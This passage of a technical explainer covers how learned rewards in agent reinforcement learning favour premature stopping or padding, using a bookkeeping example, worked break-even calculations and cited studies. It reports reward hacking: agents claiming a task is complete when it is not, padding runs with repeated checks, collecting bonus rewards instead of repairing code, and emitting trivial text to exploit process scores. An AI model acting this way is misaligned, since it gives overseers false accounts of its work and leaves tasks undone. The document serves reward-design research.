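# Premature stopping and length bias in learned rewards for multi-step agents

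## What a learned reward scores and how an agent decides to stop

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an accounting system, so that it can work through a task in many actions instead of giving a single reply. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For some tasks a program can compute the score, for instance by running the agent's code against a set of tests. For many others no such program exists, so developers use another trained model to produce the score, which is then called a learned reward.

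An agent trained with a learned reward can stop prematurely, leaving part of the task undone, or pad its work with steps that raise the reward without helping to complete the task. The reward causes some badly timed endings, but not all.

### How a run ends

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with either a tool request or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text so far, and queries the model again. A step is one action together with the environment's response. A trajectory, or run, is everything the agent sees and does on one task, from the instruction to the end.

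The cycle in Codex stops when the model writes a message instead of requesting a tool. In Bolin's example, the message tells the user that the agent has added the file they asked for. This message is a stop action, which ends the run and declares the task finished. Other systems provide a separate tool for stopping. In the simulated cases in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), an agent helps a patient get care from insurers and clinics, then closes the case by calling a tool named "finish". Neither design requires the work to be complete before the agent can stop.

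A run can also be ended by something other than the agent's decision to stop, which is called truncation. In *PACT* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, a run ends when the agent gives its final answer or reaches a maximum number of turns. Truncation provides different information from a stop action. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, points out that when a run is forced to end, the agent's own final judgement is not observed.

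Stopping is an action the agent can choose at every step. *CaRT* (2025), which trains agents to stop gathering information once they have enough, models this as a choice between "continue" and "terminate". The agent receives a reward only when it terminates, and the reward depends on how good an answer the information gathered so far supports. The reward is multiplied by a factor of at most 1 for each step, so when the factor is below 1, agents that take longer receive less for an equally good answer.

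Reinforcement learning changes how likely an agent is to choose the stop action at each point. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which many current methods descend. REINFORCE samples several attempts at a task and subtracts a baseline (roughly, the expected score on that task) from each attempt's score. It then makes the actions in attempts that scored above the baseline more likely and the actions in the rest less likely. If runs that end after five steps tend to score above the baseline, training makes every action in those runs more likely, including the closing message, and after enough updates the agent routinely stops after five steps. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the update uses the score and the actions but no information about why the score was high.

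### Where the score comes from when no program can check the work

In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey the alternatives to automatic checkers. Checkers give a clear pass or fail, but they usually need a known right answer, and many give feedback only at the end of a run. Many environments that agents work in offer no verifiable reward, or only sparse feedback after a long interaction, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025). Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, name financial analysis, open-ended research and analytical writing as work whose criteria are hard to specify and whose acceptable answers vary widely. Bookkeeping is partly this kind of work. A program can confirm that two totals agree, but it cannot easily check whether an agent matched a payment to the right invoice or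 to another one for the same amount.

One substitute is a reward fitted to expert demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be close to the best possible. A common way to do this is to train a discriminator, a classifier that tells expert behaviour from the agent's, and use its output as the reward. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov use a variant in which a critic compares an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns reward for being right, the model earns reward when the critic picks the model's answer, and the two train together. On a number puzzle, where a real checker was available for comparison, this method performed nearly as well as training with the checker.

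That is good evidence that demonstrations can replace a checker for single answers. The evidence is weaker for agents, because a run of many steps gives a discriminator far more information to use than a finished answer, including the run's length.

The other substitute is a judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to score a trajectory. Developers can train a judge on pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one. They can also give it written criteria. *CM2* (2026) trains tool-using agents on checklist rewards, which break the intended behaviour of each turn into yes-or-no criteria and tie each to evidence in the run. In an engineering post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that "Is this design beautiful?" was hard for a judge to answer consistently, while written design principles gave it something to grade against. The judge still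 needed several rounds of correction, because in early runs it found real defects, dismissed them and approved the work. Anthropic used this judge to guide an agent between drafts, not to train one. The same leniency would do more harm in training, where the agent's behaviour shifts towards whatever the judge approves.

Both substitutes are proxies for the true objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r* and the score used in training as r̃, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. In their account, training exploits the gap because a scorer compresses many qualities into one number, so different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, training moves the agent towards it. To detect the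 gap, a developer needs a trusted check, which is a costly but reliable test of success, such as expert review or hidden tests, that is kept out of training.

### One score for the run, or one for each step

An outcome reward gives one score to the whole run, while a process reward scores each step. In mathematics, a process reward can be based on whether a line of reasoning is correct, but Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that an agent's actions often have no clear-cut correctness. Clicking the wrong button may do no harm, because the agent can go back. Visiting a login page takes the agent away from its target page, but may be the only way to post a comment there. They therefore train their process reward on the probability that the run will succeed after a given action, which they call promise, and the change in that probability from one action to the next, which they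 call progress.

Padding can raise an agent's reward when step scores measure correctness rather than progress. If an agent repeats a check it has already done correctly, a correctness reward credits the step again, while a progress reward would give it about zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that process rewards often work better than outcome rewards for choosing among finished attempts or searching for a good next step. They report that the advantage is less clear in training, where outcome rewards can do better and agents can exploit noisy step scores.

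Stopping also has a different effect under each kind of reward. With an outcome reward, the agent receives its score when it stops, while with a process reward, stopping means it receives none of the rewards or penalties that the remaining steps would have brought.

### Eight steps of bookkeeping

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile a month of supplier invoices with its bank payments, a job that takes eight steps. Steps 1 to 5 are easy. The agent opens the invoices, downloads the bank statement, matches the payments whose amounts agree exactly, looks for duplicates, and adds up what is left over. Only one payment remains unmatched, and in step 6 the agent has to find out what it was for. It succeeds 40% of the time. Step 7 enters the correction in the ledger, and step 8 confirms that the accounts agree and files the result. An accountant who goes through the ledger line by line could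 serve as the trusted check, but the company cannot afford that for every training run, so it uses a learned reward.

The agent in the short run stops after step 5. In its summary, it lists the invoices it matched, gives the totals, and confidently states that the account is reconciled. Most of this is true, but the stray payment is still there.

In the complete run, the agent traces the payment to two invoices that the company settled together, less a credit note. It enters the correction, confirms the balance, and stops after step 8.

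The padded run starts like the others, but after step 5 the agent matches the same payments again, looks for duplicates again, and recomputes the total. It repeats these checks once more, then stops without attempting step 6. The log is longer than that of the complete run and looks more careful, but the ledger is in the same state as in the short run. A long run can therefore stop prematurely too, because stopping is premature whenever part of the task remains undone.

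*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on research tasks, reports a run much like the short one. The model, qwen3.7-max, stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis, an alternative it rejected, and a test that could disprove the hypothesis. It then said it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction, though it had written no experiment code. In this case, automatic scoring detected the failure and gave the run zero.

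*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined runs in which an agent claimed success but the environment's records showed otherwise, such as when the agent said it had processed a refund that was not in the database. In customer-service conversations, the judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. In a second set of tasks, the judges saw only the agent's software calls and relied on the volume of activity instead. Relying on closing language would favour short runs, while relying on volume would favour padded ones, so the direction of a judge's error can depend on what it gets to read.

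### Three causes of a badly timed ending

The reward may favour stopping early. The judge might score a confident summary as highly as a finished reconciliation, or a failed attempt at step 6 might score lower than no attempt. Training would then make the agent more likely to stop after step 5, even if it could often trace the payment. Termination bias is a reward's built-in tendency to favour ending a run, regardless of what the task requires. Survival bias is the opposite tendency, to favour prolonging it.

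An agent may stop because it cannot do the next step. If it does not know how to trace the payment, it can do little except stop or repeat itself. Stopping here is not a mistake if the agent says that the payment remains unexplained. *CodeActionBench* instructs its agents to call "done" when the task is complete or when they cannot proceed. Because the call alone does not show which happened, the agents must state separately whether they succeeded.

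Vasudevan and colleagues offer the best evidence that inability can account for many early endings. Most incomplete runs in their benchmark ended because the agent chose to finish. They then gave two of the models a verified route through each case and changed nothing else. The share of runs that completed the case by a valid procedure rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The models kept any habits they had learned from past rewards, yet they mostly completed the cases once they had a route. However, a route tells an agent what is still outstanding as well as how to proceed, so some of the gain may have come from helping the agent recognize that work remained.

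That problem arises when the agent thinks the task is finished when it is not, or fails to notice that it is finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a method for classifying agents' failures, lists both premature termination and continuing after the final answer. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can judge when a task is done. Their agents work in simulated houses, see only camera images, receive no signal that an action has succeeded, and must end with a report on the state of the task. One score records whether the task is done, and a stricter one also requires a correct report. If the task is to turn on a lamp, an agent that never does so fails on both scores. An agent that turns it on but keeps moving about the house without reporting passes only on the first, so the stricter score alone would not distinguish the two agents.

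Even this test cannot always show why an agent falsely reported success, as its designers acknowledge. Most of the false reports came from agents that had made no progress at all, and such an agent behaves the same way whether it misread the scene or reports success by default whatever it sees. An Anthropic post describes a similar difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be the limit on how much text it could process, and this behaviour largely disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.5. The post does not trace the behaviour to a reward, and an observer who saw only the finished runs could have blamed any of the three causes.

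Only the first cause is a bias in the reward, and a developer who treats the other causes as reward bias can make things worse. Suppose an agent cannot trace the stray payment, and the developer lowers the score of every run that ends before step 8. The agent still cannot trace the payment, but it can avoid the penalty by repeating steps 3 to 5 to pad the run.

The causes can also act together. A 40% chance of success at step 6 reflects the agent's limited ability, but the reward determines whether trying has a higher expected score than stopping.

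## Calculating whether a reward favours stopping early or continuing

The bookkeeping agent has finished step 5 and has a 40% chance of tracing the stray payment. Whether training teaches it to try depends on the learned reward for stopping now, for trying and failing, and for finishing the job. A developer can measure these rewards by scoring a few dozen runs of each kind, then use the 40% chance to calculate whether trying has a higher expected reward than stopping.

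### The break-even chance at the hard step

Suppose the judge gives 0.6 to the short run (which stops after step 5), 0.2 to a run in which the agent tries to trace the payment and fails, and 0.9 to the complete run. An agent that tries receives 0.9 in 40% of runs and 0.2 in the other 60%, for an average of 0.48. This is less than the 0.6 it would receive for stopping, so training makes the agent less likely to try.

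More generally, if p is the chance of success, trying is worth p × (score for finishing) + (1 − p) × (score for failing), minus any step penalty for the extra steps. Setting this equal to the score for stopping and solving for p gives the break-even chance, p*:

p* = (score for stopping early − score for failing + penalty per step × extra steps) / (score for finishing − score for failing)

With the scores above and no penalty, p* is 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57. An agent with a 40% chance of success is below that threshold, so it stops. If the judge gave the short run 0.25 instead of 0.6, p* would be 0.05 / 0.7, or 0.07, and the same agent would continue.

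A step penalty raises the break-even chance. Finishing takes three extra steps, so a penalty of 0.05 per step raises p* from 0.07 to 0.29, and a penalty of 0.10 raises it to 0.50, where the agent stops again. ("Setting a step penalty" covers how large the penalty should be.) The formula assumes that a failed attempt takes as many steps as a successful one. If failures end sooner, the developer should subtract each outcome's own penalty from its score, then apply the formula without the penalty term.

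Two extreme cases are worth checking for. If a judge reads only the closing summary, an agent that fails at step 6 can write the same confident summary as one that stopped before it. Failing then scores the same as stopping, so p* is zero and the agent loses nothing by trying. If the short run scores as highly as the complete one, p* is 1, and even an agent certain of success gains nothing by continuing.

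A high break-even chance may be justified, since a failed attempt might put a wrong correction in the ledger and the company might prefer an agent that leaves doubtful payments alone. To find the bias, the developer needs the same three scores from the trusted check. Suppose the accountant would give 0.2 to the short run, 0.1 to the failed attempt and 1.0 to the complete run, which makes her break-even chance 11%. The termination bias is the gap between her 11% and the learned reward's 57%. Under the learned reward, an agent whose chance of success falls in that gap stops when she would want it to try.

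Practice at step 6 might also have raised the 40% chance to 60%, which is above break-even, but an agent that has learned to stop after step 5 gets no more practice at that step.

### Combining the scores of single steps

With a process reward, the totals depend on how the training code combines the step scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds them up, but developers also use the mean, the minimum or the product. Suppose the judge gives each easy step 0.9 but gives step 6 only 0.4, even when the agent does it correctly, because its confidence in that step is lower. Suppose also that the padded run consists of the five easy steps and ten repeated checks, all scored 0.9.

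| Way of combining | Short run (5 steps) | Complete run (8 steps) | Padded run (15 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

No row ranks the complete run first. The sum ranks it above the short run but gives the padded run twice its score. The mean, minimum and product all rank the short run above the complete one. Padding the short run does not raise its score under the mean or the minimum. Under the product, padding lowers the score considerably, though the padded run still scores slightly higher than the complete run.

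Much of the preference for stopping comes from the 0.4 given to step 6. If the judge gave a correct step 6 the same 0.9 as the easy steps, the short and complete runs would tie under the mean and the minimum, and only the product would still favour stopping (0.59 against 0.43). A developer who finds a preference for short runs should therefore check how the judge scores hard steps done well before changing how the scores are combined. The mean also rewards padding in any run that contains a weak step, because extra good steps raise the average. Ten repeated checks would lift the complete run from 0.84 to 0.87.

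The survey by Liu and colleagues mentions that models trained on mathematics problems exploit process rewards both by adding needless steps and by writing very few steps. The results of the experiments behind that remark closely match the table.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model with a reward for a correct final answer plus the sum of process rewards for each reasoning step. Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.58%. With the process reward added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training data and then fell further. In one solution, the model began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9, and continued with steps consisting of a single word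 or an emoji. The process reward correctly gave some of these low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but because the scores were positive, they still added to the sum. The total reached 146.42, while a correct answer earned a reward of only 5.

Summing step rewards can also teach a model to skip the hard part of a problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a process reward that could be negative. In one training example, a solution began with three high-scoring steps of thinking about the problem, followed by six steps of solving it, several of which were wrong and scored negatively. Training on the sum made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solving steps less likely, so the model learned to write the thinking and omit the solution. Training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, compared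 with 39.5 before training.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution received the score of its worst step. Training remained stable for more than 200 updates and reached an average of 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 they obtained by checking final answers. The minimum did poorly in the table but worked here, presumably because their process reward usually gave correct solving steps a high score. At update 270, however, the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scored each step without access to what followed, so it gave these harmless openings high scores, and a solution with only one harmless step has a high minimum. Every run that used only the process reward eventually failed this way. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3.

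### Adding a constant to every step

A judge that scores steps from 0 to 1 and one that scores them from −1 to 0 can rank steps identically, yet summing their scores can give the agent opposite incentives. In the bookkeeping example, subtracting 1 from every step score reverses the order of the runs, with totals of −0.5 for the short run, −1.3 for the complete run and −1.5 for the padded run.

Subtracting a constant c from each step lowers the total score of a run of T steps by c × T. The difference between two runs therefore changes by c times the difference in their lengths, so the subtraction is sure to preserve their order only when all runs have equal length. The complete run has three more steps than the short one, and those steps score 0.73 on average, so the complete run stays ahead if c is less than 0.73 and falls behind if c is greater. Multiplying all scores by the same positive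 number never changes the order, and neither does adding a constant when runs are scored by the mean or the minimum.

Some rewards built from discriminators are positive at every step and others are negative at every step, as "Fitting a reward to demonstrations without favouring short or long runs" explains. The baseline that the training code subtracts can also shift the reward at each step, though developers don't usually think of it as part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average step reward of the other solutions to the same problem from every step. When two solutions had the same total, the one with more steps lost more. The model eventually wrote each solution as a single step with an excessive number of tokens, so a developer who monitored only steps or only tokens would have misread the change. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a baseline computed over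 tokens and divided by the maximum permitted length, so that the baseline did not depend on how many steps a solution had.

Gao and colleagues deliberately shifted the step scores to stop their model from collecting reward for trivial steps. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero. Steps that score below the threshold are penalised and all others get zero, so repeating good steps adds no reward. Accuracy recovered to 30.30%. But in the bookkeeping example, a threshold of 0.9 gives the short run 0, the padded run 0 and the complete run −0.5. Gao and colleagues could accept this because a checker separately rewarded correct answers. If a developer had only the learned step scores, Clip would remove the reward for padding but favour runs that avoid the hard step.

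The effect of discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay, also depends on the reward's sign. With an outcome reward and γ = 0.95, a score that arrives three steps later is worth 0.86 of what it would be worth now. The break-even chance in the first example rises from 0.57 to 0.71, because both outcomes of trying arrive late while the score for stopping arrives at once. If the scores were negative, delay would make them less bad, and discounting would favour continuing. Discounting also limits what an agent can gain from endless padding. With γ = 0.9, repeating forever a step that scores 0.9 is worth 9, but five such steps are worth only 3.7, so the agent would still go on padding.

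### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Developers often add small bonuses for good working habits, and these can outweigh the reward for the result. A 2026 Stanford student project measured this by training a network with about 7,000 parameters to direct a language model in repairing faulty Python programs. At each of up to 20 steps, the network chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, running the tests or terminating. It earned 1 point for terminating with all the tests passing. One version of the reward added eight further terms, including 0.02 for the first test run after an edit, 0.05 for each test that an edit fixed, and 0.05 for writing a valid new test. Another version had no bonuses and a small penalty for tokens and test runs.

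The network's runs averaged 5.2 steps under the charge and 14.5 under the bonuses, while terminations fell from 19% of its actions to 4%. The share of actions spent running tests rose from 8% to 31%. The network trained on bonuses repaired none of the 29 held-out programs in any of the five repetitions of the experiment. In four of them, it had passed 80% to 90% of a smaller evaluation set early in training, before it learned to collect bonuses instead, so a lack of ability does not explain the failure. The collapse happened even though the students had already restricted the bonus for running tests to prevent simple repetition. The experiment covers one set of bonuses on one small system, so it shows how the failure works more than how common it is.

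The problem is an old one. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The developer chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

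γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonus is simply the change in potential. Over a whole run, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). An agent that goes round in a circle gives back on one part of the lap what it earned on another. Individual steps on the lap can still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so a developer who sees such steps in a log need not conclude that the shaping is broken.

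The best behaviour under the original reward is still the best after these bonuses are added. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best behaviour, unless the developer knows more about the task. The Stanford bonuses for running and writing tests were of another kind, because the network kept them whatever it did afterwards.

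The guarantee needs one more condition when runs can end, because the cancellation leaves Φ(last state), which can differ between runs that stop in different places. Suppose the bookkeeping agent earns 1 for a complete reconciliation and 0 otherwise, and the developer adds a potential that starts at 0, is 0.6 after step 5, and ends at 0.2 after a failed attempt or 0.9 after a success. Without the potential, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. With it, stopping after step 5 is worth 0.6, failing is worth 0.2 and finishing is worth 1.9, so p* rises from 0 to 0.24 and an agent with a 20% chance of success now stops.

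The remedy is to set the potential to zero once the run has ended. The stop action then moves the agent from a state with potential 0.6 to one with potential 0, which earns −0.6 and cancels the shaping reward it had accumulated. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally removes the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to remove its potential. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the rule also works when runs end at different times and in different states, so it suits an agent that decides when to stop. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule, leaving potential in the final states to speed up learning. This can change the best behaviour, so a later stage of the procedure corrects for it.

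Gao and colleagues' other method, Delta, has a similar effect using process scores. It rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and gives the last step no reward. The later scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score however long the solution is. The three bookkeeping runs would all receive 0.9, and only the outcome reward would distinguish them. Delta reached 30.68% on MATH, and Delta with Clip reached 31.44%. Both are close to the 30.58% from rewarding correct answers alone, so for this model the methods did more to prevent damage than to improve accuracy.

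Shaping of this kind cannot correct errors in the underlying reward. If the outcome score ranks the short run above a 40% chance of finishing, that ranking stays the same after shaping.

### Paying for changes in estimated value

The same cancellation occurs in progress rewards, which credit each step with the change in the run's estimated value. These credits sum to the final estimate minus the initial one, no matter how many redundant steps the agent takes in between.

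*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that answer difficult questions by searching through documents. A frozen copy of the original model reads everything the agent has seen so far and assigns a probability to the known correct answer. The gap after k tool calls, d_k, is the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, plus a small constant. It shrinks as the agent gathers evidence. The value is log(d_0 / d_k), so the next call earns log(d_k / d_{k+1}). A search that halves the gap earns log 2, about 0.69, whatever the gap's size. Ten repeated searches that leave the gap unchanged earn zero.

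On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches in a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with TRACE scored 35.6, against 30.0 for the same model trained only on final answers. TRACE also lengthened the agent's searches earlier in training. Accuracy rose too, so the extra steps were probably not just padding. The experiments do not establish that telescoping caused the gain. Tao and colleagues also tried rewarding raw changes in log-probability, which telescope just as well, and the model scored 32.4. Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs.

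In practice, TRACE does not telescope exactly, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. The benefit of a search may appear only when the agent opens a document it found, so TRACE gives each call a weighted average of the credits for itself and the next two. This again gives the agent a small opportunity to gain from padding. If the agent opens the decisive document on its first call and two more calls follow, the first call receives 41% of the credit. If it makes two pointless searches beforehand, the three calls together receive all of it. A separate reward for the correct final answer limits this effect.

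A larger difficulty is that the value estimate may be wrong for the state in which the agent stops. Suppose a judge estimates the value of the bookkeeping run at 0.8 after step 5, because five tidy steps look like a nearly finished job, and at 0.2 after a failed attempt or 0.9 after completion. The credits total 0.8 for stopping and average 0.48 for trying, and the break-even chance of success is 0.86. Padding earns nothing, as intended, but the reward for stopping early equals the judge's estimate, so the break-even formula applies again with estimated values in place of scores.

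Setting the final potential to zero prevents this, because the stop action then subtracts the whole potential, including the overestimate. The credits still indicate which steps were useful, but they don't affect which ending earns the most reward. A separate outcome score determines that, so it has to be sound. TRACE has such a score because it trains on questions with short, known answers, which a task like reconciling a ledger lacks. Tao and colleagues also doubt that their value estimate would work as well for long or open-ended results.

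Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, try to assign credit without known answers. They run the agent several times on the same question, group the final answers by meaning, and weight each group by how common it is and how well the retrieved evidence supports it. A step earns credit for how much it raises the probability of its own run's final answer, multiplied by the weight of that answer's group. These credits also telescope. Hu and colleagues include the evidence because a wrong answer can be the most common one, but this may not be enough to prevent premature stopping. If most bookkeeping runs end after step 5 with a report that the account is reconciled, those reports form the largest group, and the five easy steps supply plenty of real evidence that seems to support them.

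Their training code then adjusts the rewards in a way that the telescoping proof does not cover. It adds a reward for the final answer, subtracts from each step's reward the average over all steps of all runs on that question, and divides by the standard deviation. Because the subtraction shifts every step's reward by the same amount, a repeated check that previously earned zero now earns a negative reward if the average was positive, and a positive reward if the average was negative. To find out whether such a system favours stopping early or continuing, a developer therefore has to add up the rewards after this adjustment.

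## Fitting a reward to demonstrations without favouring short or long runs

Suppose the bookkeeping company has no judge it trusts but has records of its accountants reconciling earlier months. It can train a discriminator on these records and convert the discriminator's output into a reward for the agent. The formula used for this conversion can determine whether the agent gains by ending its runs or by prolonging them.

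### Training the discriminator

Most methods of this kind follow generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The agent attempts some tasks, and the training code records what it saw and did at each step.
2. The code mixes these steps with steps from the expert's demonstrations and trains the discriminator to tell them apart. Its output, D, is the estimated probability that a step is the expert's.
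3. A formula converts D into a reward for each of the agent's steps.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the high-reward steps more likely, and the cycle starts again.

For a fully trained discriminator, D is the step's share of the expert's steps divided by the sum of its shares of the expert's steps and the agent's steps. If looking up a credit note makes up 3% of the accountants' steps and 1% of the agent's, D is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. When the agent behaves exactly like the expert, D is 0.5 for every step they take.

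Before copying formulas from a paper, it helps to check which class D refers to. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a training objective in which D is the probability that a step is the agent's, but its reward formulas are correct only if D is the probability that the step is the expert's. Code that followed both literally would reward the agent for behaving unlike the expert.

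### How the sign of the reward affects stopping

Three formulas are common. The table gives their values in natural logarithms.

| Reward | Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative | log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Log-odds | log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards increase with D, so they rank steps in the same order by how much they look like the expert's. They differ in whether taking a step is better than taking none. Training code usually gives zero reward after a run ends. The positive reward causes survival bias because any further step is worth more than zero, even one that the discriminator confidently attributes to the agent. Under the negative reward, even a perfect imitation of the expert receives a reward below zero, so the agent gains by ending the run, which is called termination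 bias.

Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and gives every bookkeeping step a D of 0.5. The positive reward totals 3.5 for the short run, 5.5 for the complete run and 10.4 for the padded run. The negative reward gives the same totals with minus signs, so the short run scores highest. Both formulas rank the runs purely by length, whereas the log-odds reward gives all three runs zero.

### A detour that earns more than the expert's route

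The positive reward can favour a longer run even when the discriminator is fully trained. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the run. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, and to state 2 again before reaching the goal.

The move from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so its D is 0.5 and its reward is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3 and its reward is 1.10. The expert never moves back, so that step earns about zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are:

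Expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

Agent: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The detour carries no penalty and lets the agent collect the reward for the first move twice. Kostrikov and colleagues print the rewards in base-10 logarithms, which shrinks both totals by the same factor and doesn't change which is larger. The expert's route would earn more only if the discount factor were below about 0.73.

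Further training doesn't remove the incentive. If the agent learned to copy the expert exactly, both of the expert's moves would have a D of 0.5. The expert's route would then earn 1.38 and the detour 2.05, so the next update would push the agent away from the behaviour it had just learned.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extend the argument to tasks of any length. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and none for any other. An agent can follow the expert until one step before the end, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. This yields more discounted reward than finishing whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and about 50 times as much at 0.99.

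The negative and log-odds rewards both rank the expert's route first in the three-state example, because moving back has a D near zero and so receives a large negative reward. The negative reward encourages premature stopping in tasks where the agent can end a run quickly without succeeding.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent can perform from the sign of the reward alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls into a bad position. They fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed up and learned nothing from the demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert was doing.

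With the same positive reward, the agent did not learn to imitate human demonstrations on two tasks with a simulated Kuka robot arm. One task was to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied the 600 demonstrations.

### Giving the end of a run a learned value

Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the time after a run ends instead of assuming it is zero. When a run ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, an imaginary state it cannot leave. The training code adds this state to both the expert's and the agent's runs, and the discriminator scores it like any other. If experts end their runs and the agent keeps going, the discriminator classifies the absorbing state as the expert's and gives it a high reward. If the agent ends too many runs, the absorbing state gets a low reward.

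In the three-state example, suppose that the agent has learned to copy the expert and that D is also 0.5 in the absorbing state. Each imaginary step after the end then earns 0.69. The expert's route is worth 69.3 and the detour 68.6, because one step of the detour earns nothing and the two are otherwise the same. With an absorbing state, all runs are equally long, so adding a constant to every step no longer changes their order.

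The absorbing state has a large effect on the total reward. If its reward is r and the discount factor is γ, entering it is worth γr / (1 − γ), or 99r when γ is 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting this sum directly made training much less stable than having the agent's value estimate learn it from recorded transitions. With the learned estimate, the agent mastered the Kuka tasks quickly. The repair applies only to runs that really end, not to those that reach a time limit (see "Setting a budget and scoring runs that are cut off").

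### Runs that can end in success or failure

Jena and colleagues object that a run can often end in several ways. A robot told to pick up a glass may end the run by picking it up or by breaking it. In Kostrikov and colleagues' code, the absorbing state has a marker showing that the run has ended and zeros in every other entry. A broken glass therefore leads to the same state as a successful pickup and earns the same reward from then on.

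The discriminator still scores the last real step, so it can penalise breaking the glass, but the penalty may be too small to deter the agent. Suppose the reward is log-odds and D is 0.6 in the absorbing state, which makes entering that state worth about 40. If the discriminator rates breaking the glass as almost certainly not the expert's action, with a D of 0.01, the agent loses 4.6 and gains 40. If a correct pickup takes more than 12 steps longer and the rewards along the way are about zero, breaking the glass now is worth more because the later reward is discounted.

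To test the objection, Jena and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds, using 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. In Empty and DoorKey, a run ends only when the agent reaches its goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the run, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the run whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, a run ends at the goal or in lava. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

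| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
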